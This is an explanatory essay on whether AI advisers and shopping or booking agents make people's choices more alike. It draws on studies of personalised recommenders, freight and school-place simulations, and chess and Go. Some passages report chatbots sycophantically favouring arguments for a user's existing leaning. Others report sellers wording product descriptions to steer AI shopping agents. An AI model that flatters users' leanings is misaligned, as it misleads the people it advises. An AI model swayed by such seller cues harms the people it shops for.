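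Distinctiveness also doesn't measure how much users' lists differ from one another, since identical lists of obscure films would all score as highly distinctive. Every user's generic agent received the same catalogue and the same request, so the study's design made their lists converge, with differences only in length and by chance. For the personalised agent, the score doesn't show whether users' lists overlapped more than the lists they made themselves. Matz and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check by calculating the overlap (Jaccard index) between every pair of users' lists.

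Even if the lists differed, the differences may not have reflected the users' own tastes. An agent that gave each person a random stranger's list would preserve all the variety between people while ignoring everyone's taste. The personalised agent, which worked from each user's ChatGPT history, was partly like this. People who made unusual choices were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from it. That may be because someone's questions about work or cooking are a poor guide to which films they like.

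### What the agent knows, and how it picks

Matz and colleagues also gave agents other information. Some saw which items the person had already picked from that catalogue and had to choose different ones. Some agents chose the whole list at once, and others one item at a time. The table compares each agent's lists with people's own, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

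| What the agent knew | How it chose | Distinctiveness | Variety of content | Variety of category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All at once | −1.42 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| Nothing | One at a time | −1.57 | −0.13 | −0.69 |
| Description of the person | All at once | +0.48 | −0.17 | −0.02* |
| Description of the person | One at a time | +0.37 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| Past picks | All at once | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.04* |
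| Past picks | One at a time | +0.32 | −0.94 | −1.36 |
| Description and past picks | All at once | +0.45 | +0.02* | −0.02* |
| Description and past picks | One at a time | +0.46 | −0.58 | −0.72 |

The paper presents a trade-off in which personalisation keeps people distinctive but narrows the variety of each person's choices. The agent that had both the description and the past picks and chose everything at once seems to have avoided this. Its lists were more distinctive than people's own, with no detectable loss of variety in content or category. So the trade-off depends on how a company builds the agent.

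Choosing one item at a time narrowed the lists whatever the agent knew. An agent that picks a dozen films together can balance a comedy against a documentary. When choosing one at a time, the agents without past picks couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't do this. The agents with past picks added each choice to the history they used for the next, so a few early thrillers could lead to many more. Matz and colleagues conclude that choosing one at a time also worsened the loss of distinctiveness, but their figures for the agent that knew only past picks show the opposite. That agent was slightly more mainstream than people when choosing all at once and less mainstream than people when choosing one at a time.

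The agent in the sixth row, which used past picks and chose one film at a time, narrowed people's choices far more than any other agent. It may also be the closest to a commercial product, because people usually want one film at a time and a company that sells films has a record of what its customers have watched.

Agents that used only past picks were also the main exception to the mismatch between users and their lists. People with unusual or varied tastes were more likely to get unusual or varied lists from these agents, especially when the agent chose everything at once. Past choices seem to reveal more about someone's taste than a general description does, but an agent that relies on them alone gives people more things like those they have already chosen.

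### Sorting the menu

AI had much less effect when it only arranged the options. Participants made their own choices from catalogues that were each ordered randomly, by GPT-5.2's ranking for a general audience, or by its ranking for that particular person. The order made no significant difference to the variety of people's lists, and its only effect on distinctiveness was a small difference between the random and personalised orders.

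Participants could still see all 150 items and scroll past the top of the list, and a ranking is weaker than a specific recommendation like those in the pension experiment. Also, if the ranking led someone to replace one popular comedy with another, their distinctiveness and variety scores would barely change. Even so, a generic ranking left people's choices about as distinctive as a random order did, while a generic agent made them 1.42 standard deviations less distinctive. This suggests that fitting advice to the user matters much less when people still make the decision themselves and can easily see the alternatives.

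### Advice that agrees with the user

The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 decision tasks had no profile of the participants, but it fitted its advice to the way they said they were leaning. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported a person's leaning than one that opposed it. The conversations still brought the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions about a fifth closer together, although most experts had predicted the reverse. Both sides moved by about the same amount, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

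The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence was reasonably clear in only ten of them. In the only task with even weak evidence of a wider gap, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The narrowing didn't differ detectably between moral and non-moral decisions, or between questions with a right answer and questions of preference.

Conlon and Schwardmann think this happens because people have usually thought of the arguments for their own side already. A reason on the other side is more likely to be new to them, so it can change their decision even when the chatbot mentions fewer such reasons. Results from the more sycophantic version, which encouraged people's confidence in their leaning, support this. It was 59 points more likely to raise a consideration that supported their leaning, so people heard fewer opposing reasons, and it didn't bring the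 two sides measurably closer. People also became more confident that the right choice lay on the side they had favoured.

So sycophancy preserved differences between the two sides, but only when it was stronger than in ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and all were less sycophantic than the confidence-building version. Participants also found that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which gives companies little reason to offer it.

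Those conversations lasted about three minutes, however, and the chatbot remembered nothing about the person. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) cites recent research in which models agreed with users more when they had a stored profile of them. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year may therefore get more agreement than these participants did. But the gap shrank more among frequent users, by 0.29 standard deviations for people who used AI at least weekly and 0.07 for those who used it less. This may be because frequent users are better at getting useful information from a chatbot, or more willing to act on it.

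### Moving away from a leaning is not the same as convergence

People can move away from their leanings while the population becomes more varied. Suppose 100 people each decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger. Ninety lean towards giving little and would give $1, and ten lean towards giving a lot and would give $5. After talking to a chatbot, 45 of the 90 give $3 instead. The gap between the two groups' averages falls from $4 to $3, but the variance across all 100 people rises from 1.44 to 1.71, because the 90 who would all have given $1 now give different amounts. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge in a footnote that the gap and the polarisation of the whole population can move in opposite directions when most people lean the same way.

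The results don't establish convergence, because the earlier estimate of a 10 percent fall in variance depends on the spread within each side staying the same. If the chatbot had raised the standard deviation within each side by about 6.5 percent, total variance would not have changed. Conversations that give people different things to think about could plausibly cause such an increase.

People's choices can also converge while everyone keeps their original leaning. In one conversation that Conlon and Schwardmann published, a participant deciding how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund leaned towards savings. The chatbot asked whether a split like 80/20 would feel better, and the participant put exactly $200 in the fund. If it suggested 80/20 to every cautious person and 20/80 to every bold one, and they all agreed, the gap between the two groups could stay the same,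 but everyone within a group would hold the same portfolio. So the unchanged gap with the more sycophantic chatbot doesn't prove that choices stayed as varied, because people within each group may have become more alike.

### Simulated discussions

People also discuss their decisions with one another, which can shrink or enlarge the differences that remain after they get advice. Researchers often simulate this with agents that each hold a numerical opinion and adjust it after meeting others. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes the classic result that such populations reach agreement, form clusters or fragment, depending on how much disagreement the agents tolerate.

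In a population like this, even a small push from generic advice could have a large effect. Suppose two people rate a policy at 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and each listens only to people within three points of their own view, so they ignore each other. If the same chatbot moves both of them halfway towards 4, to 3 and 5, they begin to listen to each other and may end up agreeing completely. If the chatbot instead tells each of them what they already think, they stay at 2 and 6 and continue to ignore each other.

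Grisold and Schneider simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as one on whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played both the people and an AI assistant. Over seven rounds, each simulated person gave a rating from 1 to 5 and a short explanation, exchanged both with another person, and in most conditions also heard from the assistant. The researchers told the assistant to agree, disagree or stay neutral. They gave it either no information about the person, the person's stated opinion, or a profile with details such as religion.

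In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no information about the person changed the average rating by 0.07 points, compared with discussions that had no assistant. An assistant told to disagree changed it by 0.12 points, or by 0.21 if it also had the person's profile. The profile increased the effect of an agreeing assistant too, but made little difference to a neutral one. In groups of similar people, the neutral assistant changed the average by more than in mixed groups, 0.12 points. Grisold and Schneider suggest this is because like-minded people reinforce one another's views and a neutral assistant pulls them back towards the middle. If so, a neutral assistant would make like-minded groups on opposite sides of an issue more alike.

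The simulation doesn't directly measure whether people stay different. Its main score is how much the average rating changed, regardless of direction, so the large effect of a personalised assistant could mean that groups moved either apart or together. All the people were also simulated. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) warns that language models in such simulations tend to agree too readily and avoid intense conflict, which could make the simulated groups easier to influence than real ones. Grisold and Schneider present their findings as hypotheses for later studies to test.

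### Which kind of fitting preserves which kind of variety

The experiments suggest that the information an assistant has about the user matters more than whether its maker calls it personalised. An agent with no information about its users draws them towards the same popular items, although it can give each of them a broad selection. A general description of the user counters this pull, but the results may have little to do with that person's taste. When the agent has the user's past choices, its results relate more closely to that person but cover a narrower range, especially when it picks one item at a time. An assistant that agrees with users' leanings keeps opposing sides apart, but it may not keep people on the same side different from one another.

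The evidence that personalisation narrows the range of options each person sees is better than the evidence that it keeps people different from one another. Matz and colleagues measured the variety within each person's list, but only inferred differences between people from how popular the listed items were. They also tested only OpenAI's models, on films, books, podcasts and Facebook pages, where people have strong tastes and leave detailed records of them. Someone choosing a pension or a surgeon may have no past choices for an assistant to use, so it would have to rely on a general description of them or on whatever they think to mention.

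## Do prices, shortages and competition push choices apart again?

People who all follow the same advice may still end up with different things, as when restaurant A filled up and 40 diners had to eat elsewhere. Prices can spread people out too, because some customers switch when a crowded option becomes more expensive. Once most customers favour one firm, its rivals can gain by offering something different.

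But popularity can also attract more customers. A product that sells well collects more reviews, which bring in more buyers, and large firms can often make each unit more cheaply than small ones. Whether outcomes converge depends on which effects are stronger, and that varies by decision.

### Too few places

Students in New York City apply to high school by ranking programmes from a list of more than 900, and a central algorithm gives each student one place. The city also tells students their chance of getting into each programme, and labels it "high" if it is at least 99 percent. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, simulated a system that recommended every strong nearby programme where a student's chance was high. As more students followed the recommendations, acceptance rates fell steeply, because each estimate was calculated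 as if other students' applications would stay the same. Students with few strong programmes nearby were harmed most.

Each programme has a fixed number of places, so advice can't concentrate all the students in a few programmes, but it can cause more rejections. To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues limited how many students would see each recommendation. They tested this in a randomised trial during the 2025–26 admissions. Of the 444 students who received recommendations, 16.4 percent applied to a recommended programme. In a control group of 822, 10.5 percent applied to a programme that the system would have recommended to them. No recommended programme rejected a student from the first group. However, 444 students may be too few to crowd the programmes even without the limits, so the evidence that the limits work comes mainly from simulations.

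A chatbot that answers each person separately has no such limits. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes the same weakness in job recommenders, which rank vacancies separately for each job seeker and so can send many people to the same one. Chiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Altmann and others in which the benefits of online job-search advice shrank as more people received it. When places are limited, most of the value of recommendations comes from matching people with options that suit them in particular, according to *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), and generic advice can't do this.

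### Firms that gain by being different

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. An AI assistant knows how much each shopper values quality and recommends the best two products for that person. Some shoppers see the middle product beside the high-quality one, while others see it beside the low-quality one. The middle product's maker could cut its price to win over the shoppers comparing it with the low-quality product, but the other group would then pay less too. The maker may instead keep its price up and leave those shoppers to the cheaper, low-quality product. If so, each firm serves a different kind of customer, and purchases stay varied.

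This result depends on the assistant knowing what each shopper wants. If a generic assistant recommends the same product to everyone, rivals can specialise only in serving shoppers who don't use the assistant or who ignore its advice. The model also treats each product's quality as fixed, so it doesn't show whether firms would design more varied products.

### When popularity attracts more customers

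A small model shows how an early lead can either shrink or grow. Suppose two apps share a market, and s is the first app's share this month. Its share next month is

s^γ / (s^γ + (1 − s)^γ),

where γ measures how strongly new users favour the more popular app. If γ is 1, the shares never change. If γ is 0.5, a lead of 60 to 40 shrinks, and the first app's share goes from 60 percent to 55, 53 and 51. If γ is 2, its share goes from 60 percent to 69, 84 and 96. Queues and rising prices lower γ, while reviews, bestseller lists and economies of scale raise it. An assistant that mostly recommends the better-known app would raise it too.

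Ezaki and colleagues describe evidence that people's choices can work this way. In the 2006 MusicLab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts found that social signals made the success of songs more unequal and less predictable. A 2014 study by Pallais found that workers without a track record had trouble getting hired, which kept them from building one.

### The freight market, day by day

The freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues included both kinds of feedback. Each of the 50 shippers had one load to move every day for 30 days. In the main version, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini received a list of all 20 carriers, with their prices, customer ratings, size and specialities, and ranked its top three. Ten shippers wanted low costs, ten wanted reliability, and the rest wanted capacity, specialist skills or a balance of everything.

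The load went to the agent's first choice if that carrier had room, and otherwise to its second or third. If all three were full, nobody moved the load and the shipper paid a penalty. Together the carriers had room for 1.3 times the expected demand, so most loads could travel if the agents spread them out. At the end of the day, each carrier changed its price by this rule:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (demand / capacity − 1)].

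Demand included the loads a carrier turned away, so a carrier with requests for twice its capacity raised its price by 10 percent, up to a fixed ceiling. Customers reviewed completed shipments, so a carrier that no one used got no reviews.

On the first day, as many as 38 of the 50 agents (76 percent) put the same carrier first. When the researchers gave GPT, Claude and Gemini agents the same set of carriers, the most common first choice was the same for all three. It was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability, so the agents all had the same good reasons to pick it, but it couldn't serve them all.

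The pile-up didn't last. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74 percent to about 12 percent, and its price hit the ceiling within 13 days. Ezaki and colleagues then made prices adjust at a fifth of the normal speed. The favourite lost customers more slowly, but its share had still fallen to between 15 and 17 percent by day 30. Full trucks therefore seem to have caused most of the spread in demand, while prices affected how quickly it happened.

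Shortages also weakened the advantage of established carriers. Shippers who couldn't get the favourite, or didn't want to pay for it, tried carriers with few or no reviews. One of these had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84.

This correction was expensive and incomplete. Shippers' average surplus (the value of moving a load minus the price paid) fell by half over the month. The top three carriers' final share of first choices ranged from about 31 to 69 percent across runs, compared with 18 percent under random picking. In one of the most concentrated runs, a single carrier still attracted 58 to 68 percent of first choices from shippers who wanted reliability, capacity or specialist skills, but none from shippers who wanted low costs. The loads carriers moved were less concentrated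 than first choices because no carrier could exceed its capacity.

Ezaki and colleagues then tried several ways of preventing the pile-up. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left that day cut the top three's final share from 46 percent to 29 percent. The agents spread out from the first day, when the HHI of their first choices was 0.11 instead of 0.31. Shippers' surplus more than doubled compared with the standard market. The combined gain to shippers and carriers rose by about a fifth as fewer loads went unmoved, so the shippers' gain didn't come at the carriers' expense.

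Dividing the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect. The top three's share was 41 percent, not significantly below 46 percent, though five runs could easily miss a modest difference. Results over the month differed by vendor. In the matching single-vendor runs, the final share was about 43 percent with GPT and 51 percent with Gemini, but never above 31 percent with Claude. The mixed market's share was close to the average of the single-vendor results, so mixing vendors seems to have added little variety beyond averaging their differences.

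The length of the list mattered more. When each GPT agent saw a random selection of ten or fewer carriers, the top three's final share stayed between 26 and 31 percent, because the favourite was missing from many of the lists. An online shop could keep purchases varied in the same way by showing people different short lists, even if they all use the same agent.

A simulation can't establish how strong these effects are in real freight markets. The researchers chose the spare capacity, the price rule and the penalty, all of which affect how quickly demand spreads out. Carriers couldn't enter the market, close down, set prices strategically or tailor their sales pitches to the agents. The 50 agents also had the same instructions apart from their priorities, whereas real firms would set up their agents in different ways, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day pile-up as a worst case. The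 simulation had no human shippers for comparison, so it can't show that AI made choices more concentrated than they would otherwise have been.

### Choosing differently without feedback

The freight agents could see new prices and their own failed shipments every day. People often have to choose before they get such feedback, for example when they submit one set of university applications. They can then avoid a crowd only by predicting where others will go.

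The classic version of this problem is the El Farol bar, which is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to go, and the bar has room for 60. If they all use the same rule to predict attendance and it predicts a quiet night, all 100 go. If they all then predict a busy night the next week, nobody goes. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that identical prediction strategies lead to repeating cycles or wasted capacity in a closely related game. Attendance can stay near capacity when strategies are diverse and uncorrelated, according to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026).

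People do fairly well at such problems. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which people decided whether to enter a market with limited room. The number who entered settled near the efficient level, although individuals' choices remained hard to predict.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can avoid giving the same answers as one another. The researchers asked 301 people and 16 models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match a partner's answer without communicating, or give a different one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' instructions only described a reward. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

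| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Copies of the same model agreed less than half as often when rewarded for differing, but they still agreed 27 percent of the time. The agreement rate is also the HHI of the answers, so this is equivalent to choosing among about four equally popular options. For people, the equivalent is more than 25 options.

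Differing should be the easier task. With n options, a player who picks at random will differ from the partner with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 90 percent for ten restaurants. But two copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will never differ. The need for an obscure answer often appeared in the models' written reasoning, but copies of a model can easily produce the same obscure answer. The models could generate alternatives, since two copies agreed only 12 percent of the time when Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random. Raising the temperature made no significant difference, and giving the models varied personal profiles didn't close the gap with people.

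These results weaken the argument that markets will correct convergence. That argument assumes that people who would lose by joining a crowd will go elsewhere. If they ask the same assistant how to avoid the crowd, it may send many of them to the same alternative. Feedback can still separate them later, as it did in the freight market, but by then some people will have missed a place or overpaid.

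The questions were artificial, however, and the tests covered only models available in November 2025. Performance also varied widely between models. When the questions rewarded different answers, copies of Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer 93 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason step by step did better than the others.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 11 smaller open ones. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, the commercial models came close to the best possible joint result, while several of the open models came closer to the worst. One copy of a model was Player 1 and the other was Player 2, which may have helped them choose differently, whereas diners asking a chatbot for a quiet restaurant aren't numbered this way.

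Avoiding one partner's choice is also easier than spreading a crowd across options. In games with teams of two or three agents and three options, nearly all the open models did worse than game theory's standard benchmark for players who can't coordinate. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the commercial models in these games because of the cost, so it's unclear how well those models would do.

### Shopping agents and sellers

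In the shopping experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the AI agents responded to prices about as strongly as human shoppers do. A 1 percent price rise reduced sales of a product with a small market share by about 1.6 to 2.2 percent, depending on the model. Higher prices could therefore push AI shoppers towards other products, but the rise might have to be large. For Claude Sonnet 4, the odds of choosing a product follow

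new odds = old odds × (new price / old price)^−1.62.

This model chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time. If it responds to watch prices as it does on average across all eight kinds of product, the Fitbit's price would have to rise by about 74 percent to bring that figure down to 25 percent. Such a rise is unlikely to last, because a manufacturer can usually make more watches, unlike a restaurant, which can't add 40 seats in an evening.

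The agents also tended to choose popular products. A product with twice as many reviews could cost 17 to 37 percent more and still be chosen as often. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. If a shop gives such badges to products that already sell well, AI shoppers could greatly widen a small lead in sales.

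Updating a model can quickly end a product's lead. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the most frequently chosen office lamp and toilet paper both changed, though the products on sale stayed the same. One Fitbit model lost 25 percentage points of market share. Updates like this make it harder for one brand to stay dominant, but they don't necessarily make shoppers' choices more varied at any given time, because everyone using the model may switch to the new favourite together.

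Sellers can also try to change what agents buy. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the description of one product in each category, using only its real features. On average, the product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but the most successful one added 23.6 points. The researchers changed one seller's description at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every seller rewrote theirs. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that such cues shift agents' choices substantially and predictably.

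Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much money such wording is worth. They showed models two equivalent products, added a phrase such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. Six of the phrases won at least 95 percent of choices when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent.

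Competition between sellers could increase or reduce variety. The maker of an obscure product can use persuasive wording to take sales from the market leader, but only the leader can honestly claim to be the bestseller. If every seller uses the same tactics, their effects may cancel out, as they largely did when all the invented skincare brands in Chu and Hou's experiment claimed clinical evidence. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which sellers wrote web pages to make search assistants promote their products. Each seller had an incentive to do this, but the assistants recommended all the products less often as more sellers did it.

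### Which decisions correct themselves

These effects are strongest for scarce things that suppliers can't quickly produce more of. The table sorts some common decisions by what happens when many people want the same option.

| Decision | What happens when demand piles up | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant tables, school places, jobs, homes | Some people miss out or pay more | Strong |
| Watches, washing machines | Stocks may run low, then factories make more | Strong at first, then weak |
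| Films, music, apps | Nearly everyone can have the same one | Weak |
| Beliefs, baby names | Nothing runs out and no price rises | None |

Shares in a company are also scarce. If a million people follow advice to buy the same share, they have to buy it from existing owners, so the price rises until enough of them are willing to sell. The people who took the advice may end up with similar portfolios, but other investors then hold less of the company.

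A film on a streaming service doesn't run out, and one more viewer costs the company almost nothing. Popularity usually makes the film easier to find. Choices can still spread out somewhat, because viewers get bored and producers can make films for audiences that the hits don't satisfy. But those films are harder to find if viewers rely on an assistant that never mentions them.

No producer loses sales when everyone holds the same belief. Baby names, like beliefs, have no price, and any number of parents can choose the same one, though parents who want a rare name may avoid the popular ones. If they all ask the same chatbot for something unusual, they run into the same problem as in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment with models, and they may not find out that other families chose the same name until their children start school.

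## What do records of real decisions show so far?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations or from experiments that lasted no more than a few weeks. Researchers have also studied records of real choices in fields where algorithms are widely used, including chess, Go, online shopping, science and fund management. Hardly any of the people in these records were using chatbots, so the value of each case depends on how closely it resembles someone making a decision with a chatbot's advice.

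### Chess openings

Players on the chess website Lichess can ask a program called Stockfish to analyse their finished games. Stockfish rates every move and shows which move would have been best. It is much stronger than any human. Magnus Carlsen, at his peak, could have expected to win about 12 games in 1,000 against it. *Who Benefits from AI?*, by Riedl and Bogert, follows 52,251 people through up to 50 games each against the site's bots. Players had Stockfish analyse 15 percent of these games, and 29 percent of players used it at least once.

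Riedl and Bogert examined whether this made people's openings more alike. Players who had used the analysis more did have a narrower range of openings as a group, but keen players might both study more and settle on the same popular openings. Riedl and Bogert separated these explanations by using the website's own updates, which could change the analysis feature without changing the players. Lichess had 42 major updates between 2020 and 2023. Riedl and Bogert counted the 24 whose release notes contained the word "analysis" as changes to the AI feature, and the other 18 as unrelated to it.

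For each day, they drew 100 games at random, scored the variety of openings as one minus the Gini coefficient, and averaged the score over 100 such draws. They then compared the days just before and after each update, and did the same for 100 dates without an update. The table shows the changes, measured in standard deviations of the daily score. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

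| Event | 15 days before and after | 30 days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No update | −0.06* | −0.04* |
| Update unrelated to AI analysis | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Update to AI analysis | −0.14 | −0.27 |

The unrelated updates serve as a control group. If any update draws attention to the site and changes who plays, that effect should appear after both kinds of update, so the difference between them (0.33 standard deviations over 15 days) should reflect the AI feature.

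This design is clever but has several weaknesses. The comparison shows the effect of AI advice only if the updates led people to use more of it, and an update can mention "analysis" just because it fixes a bug or moves a button. Updates also came about every three weeks, so many of the 15-day windows contain another update, as do nearly all of the 30-day windows, which gave the largest effect. The statistical tests account for the same day appearing in several windows, but they don't separate the effects of updates that came close together.

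The rise after unrelated updates is also hard to explain. Riedl and Bogert suggest that new puzzles and lessons gave players broader skills, but the puzzles they describe teach tactics such as forks and pins, which have little to do with openings. If something else caused the rise, it may not be a fair baseline for the AI updates. Without that baseline, the evidence for a fall over 15 days is fairly weak (p = 0.043).

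Riedl and Bogert concede that players may simply have converged on better moves, in which case some of the lost variety was bad play. They reply that variety fell mainly among people who used the AI, but that would also happen if the AI taught its users better openings. After accounting for motivation, they also found that using the AI's analysis didn't make people play more accurately on average, which is a stronger reply. Switching to better openings should have raised players' accuracy a little, although accuracy is measured over the whole game and might barely reflect a better start.

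Good chess doesn't require everyone to open the same way. Players' first moves became more varied over the centuries as knowledge of the game grew. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* measures this variety as entropy. Between 1400 and 1800 it was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. In top-level human games at the end of the twentieth century it was 1.87 bits, equivalent to fewer than four equally popular moves. For AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, the entropy of its first-move preferences after a million training steps was 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally popular moves.

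Stockfish resembles a chatbot in that it is free, people choose when to use it, and a very large number of them consult the same source. Its suggestions come after the game and affect later choices only if the player remembers and accepts them, so they are advice rather than delegation. But chess players all want to win, and the best move in a position is the same for everyone, whereas the right career or restaurant depends partly on personal taste. Convergence should therefore be stronger in chess than in most decisions. However, players requested analysis for only about one game in seven, so even a large effect on those who use it would look small across all games.

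### Go, measured three ways

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and in February 2017 professionals got Leela, the first such program they could use themselves. Nearly every serious player now trains with AI, so the savings model from earlier predicts a large fall in variety.

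*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) seems to show that AI can make decisions more diverse. The researchers analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the program KataGo to compare each move with the best one available. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

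They also measured how soon each game departed from every earlier game in their data. If a game's first nine moves had occurred before in the same order, but the tenth made the sequence new, the game scored 60 − 10 = 50 for novelty. Novelty scores normally fall over time, because a growing record of games makes it harder to do something new, but they jumped after 2016. New moves also became much better. Before 2016, they scored 0.61 points lower than familiar moves on the quality index, but afterwards they scored only about 0.09 lower.

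The professionals did more than repeat KataGo's moves. About 60 percent of their moves differed from its choice, and the quality of those moves rose too. Their replies to opponents' moves that KataGo wouldn't have played also improved.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers a much longer period, using 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Beheim measured variety mainly by the first two moves, which largely determine what kind of opening follows, and expressed it as the number of equally popular pairs of moves that would be just as varied. Variety rose in the 1970s and early 1980s. Around 1985, one pair of moves suddenly became popular and displaced many rarer ones. Variety then fell to a low in 1996 and a still lower one in 2012. When AI arrived, variety rose moderately. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but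 within a few years the pace of change had returned to its pre-AlphaGo level.

Most of the fall in variety therefore happened without superhuman AI, as small groups of players merged into larger ones. At the peak in the early 1980s, there were about half as many players as now. Youngblood and colleagues cite these two studies as a warning against treating a burst of novelty as a lasting change.

The two findings are compatible because choices can be new without being varied, as when a chatbot sends everyone to the same obscure restaurant. Suppose that 10,000 recorded games begin with sequence A and only five with sequence B. A new game that begins with A will usually match some earlier game for many more moves than one that begins with B. If every player switches from A to B on a program's advice, their games will all start the same way, but each will usually diverge from all earlier games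 sooner than before.

Something similar seems to have happened in the corners of the board, where play usually begins. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves that professionals exchanged in the first contested corner. Players have developed hundreds of standard patterns for these exchanges, which are meant to leave both sides equally well placed. The four most common patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of those played each year from 2003 until Leela's release, and as much as 37 percent afterwards. The HHI rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before, but soon accounted for 18.7 percent of play.

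Beheim's main measure couldn't detect this, because two players can choose different points for their first stones and then play the same pattern around them. Beheim did find a related change a few moves later. In one large family of openings, the number of common continuations grew enormously in the internet era, then shrank after AI arrived.

The corner patterns are the best evidence that a shared AI adviser has made real decisions more alike. The share of the top patterns had been stable for about 15 years and roughly tripled soon after the programs became available. Gradual merging of groups of players can't easily explain such a sudden jump. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, replayed 300 years of human games. Human moves matched the program's choices more and more often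 over that period, with a steep increase since 2017. The earlier trend suggests that people had been slowly finding the same good moves themselves.

The timing is less clear for some aspects of the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly fights in different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. The measure describes playing style, not variety, but it shows that professional Go was already changing before AlphaGo. Computers may still have influenced the earlier change, since weaker Go programs were improving at the time.

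Almost all professionals gained access to AI at about the same time, so most of these studies have no control group. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes an exception, a natural experiment with Go players in the South Korean army, who didn't have the AI program their peers were using. Their play did not improve significantly, while their peers' did. This is good evidence that AI caused the rise in quality. Comparing the two groups' openings could show whether it also caused the fall in variety.

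The convergence was strongest among the best players. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. These programs are so much better than any human that even a champion should give their advice a weight close to 1, although experts should normally give advice less weight. Choi and colleagues add that the programs estimate each side's chance of winning without explaining why, so stronger players may be better able to understand a suggestion and follow it up.

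Much of the game of Go remains varied. Professionals now spend less time on the corner patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare with a program. In Shin and colleagues' data, 99 percent of games differed from every earlier game by move 21.

As a guide to chatbots, Go is close to an extreme case, because the players all consult programs they know to be superhuman and all want the same thing. Deciding how to file a tax return or which battery lasts longest is a little like this, since there is a right answer and the user mainly wants to find it, but choosing a film is not. Go also shows that competition may fail to keep people's choices different, since professionals converged on a small number of patterns even though a player can gain by surprising an opponent.

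### Recommendations in online shops

Online shoppers are more like chatbot users than Go professionals are, because shoppers vary in taste and are making everyday purchases. Many shops recommend products based on patterns in past purchases, as in "people who bought this also bought". *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) used a theoretical model to explain how such a system could make each person's purchases more varied but total sales more concentrated. The system has little information about products that few people have bought, so it tends to recommend the same popular products to many customers, some of whom may not have known about them.

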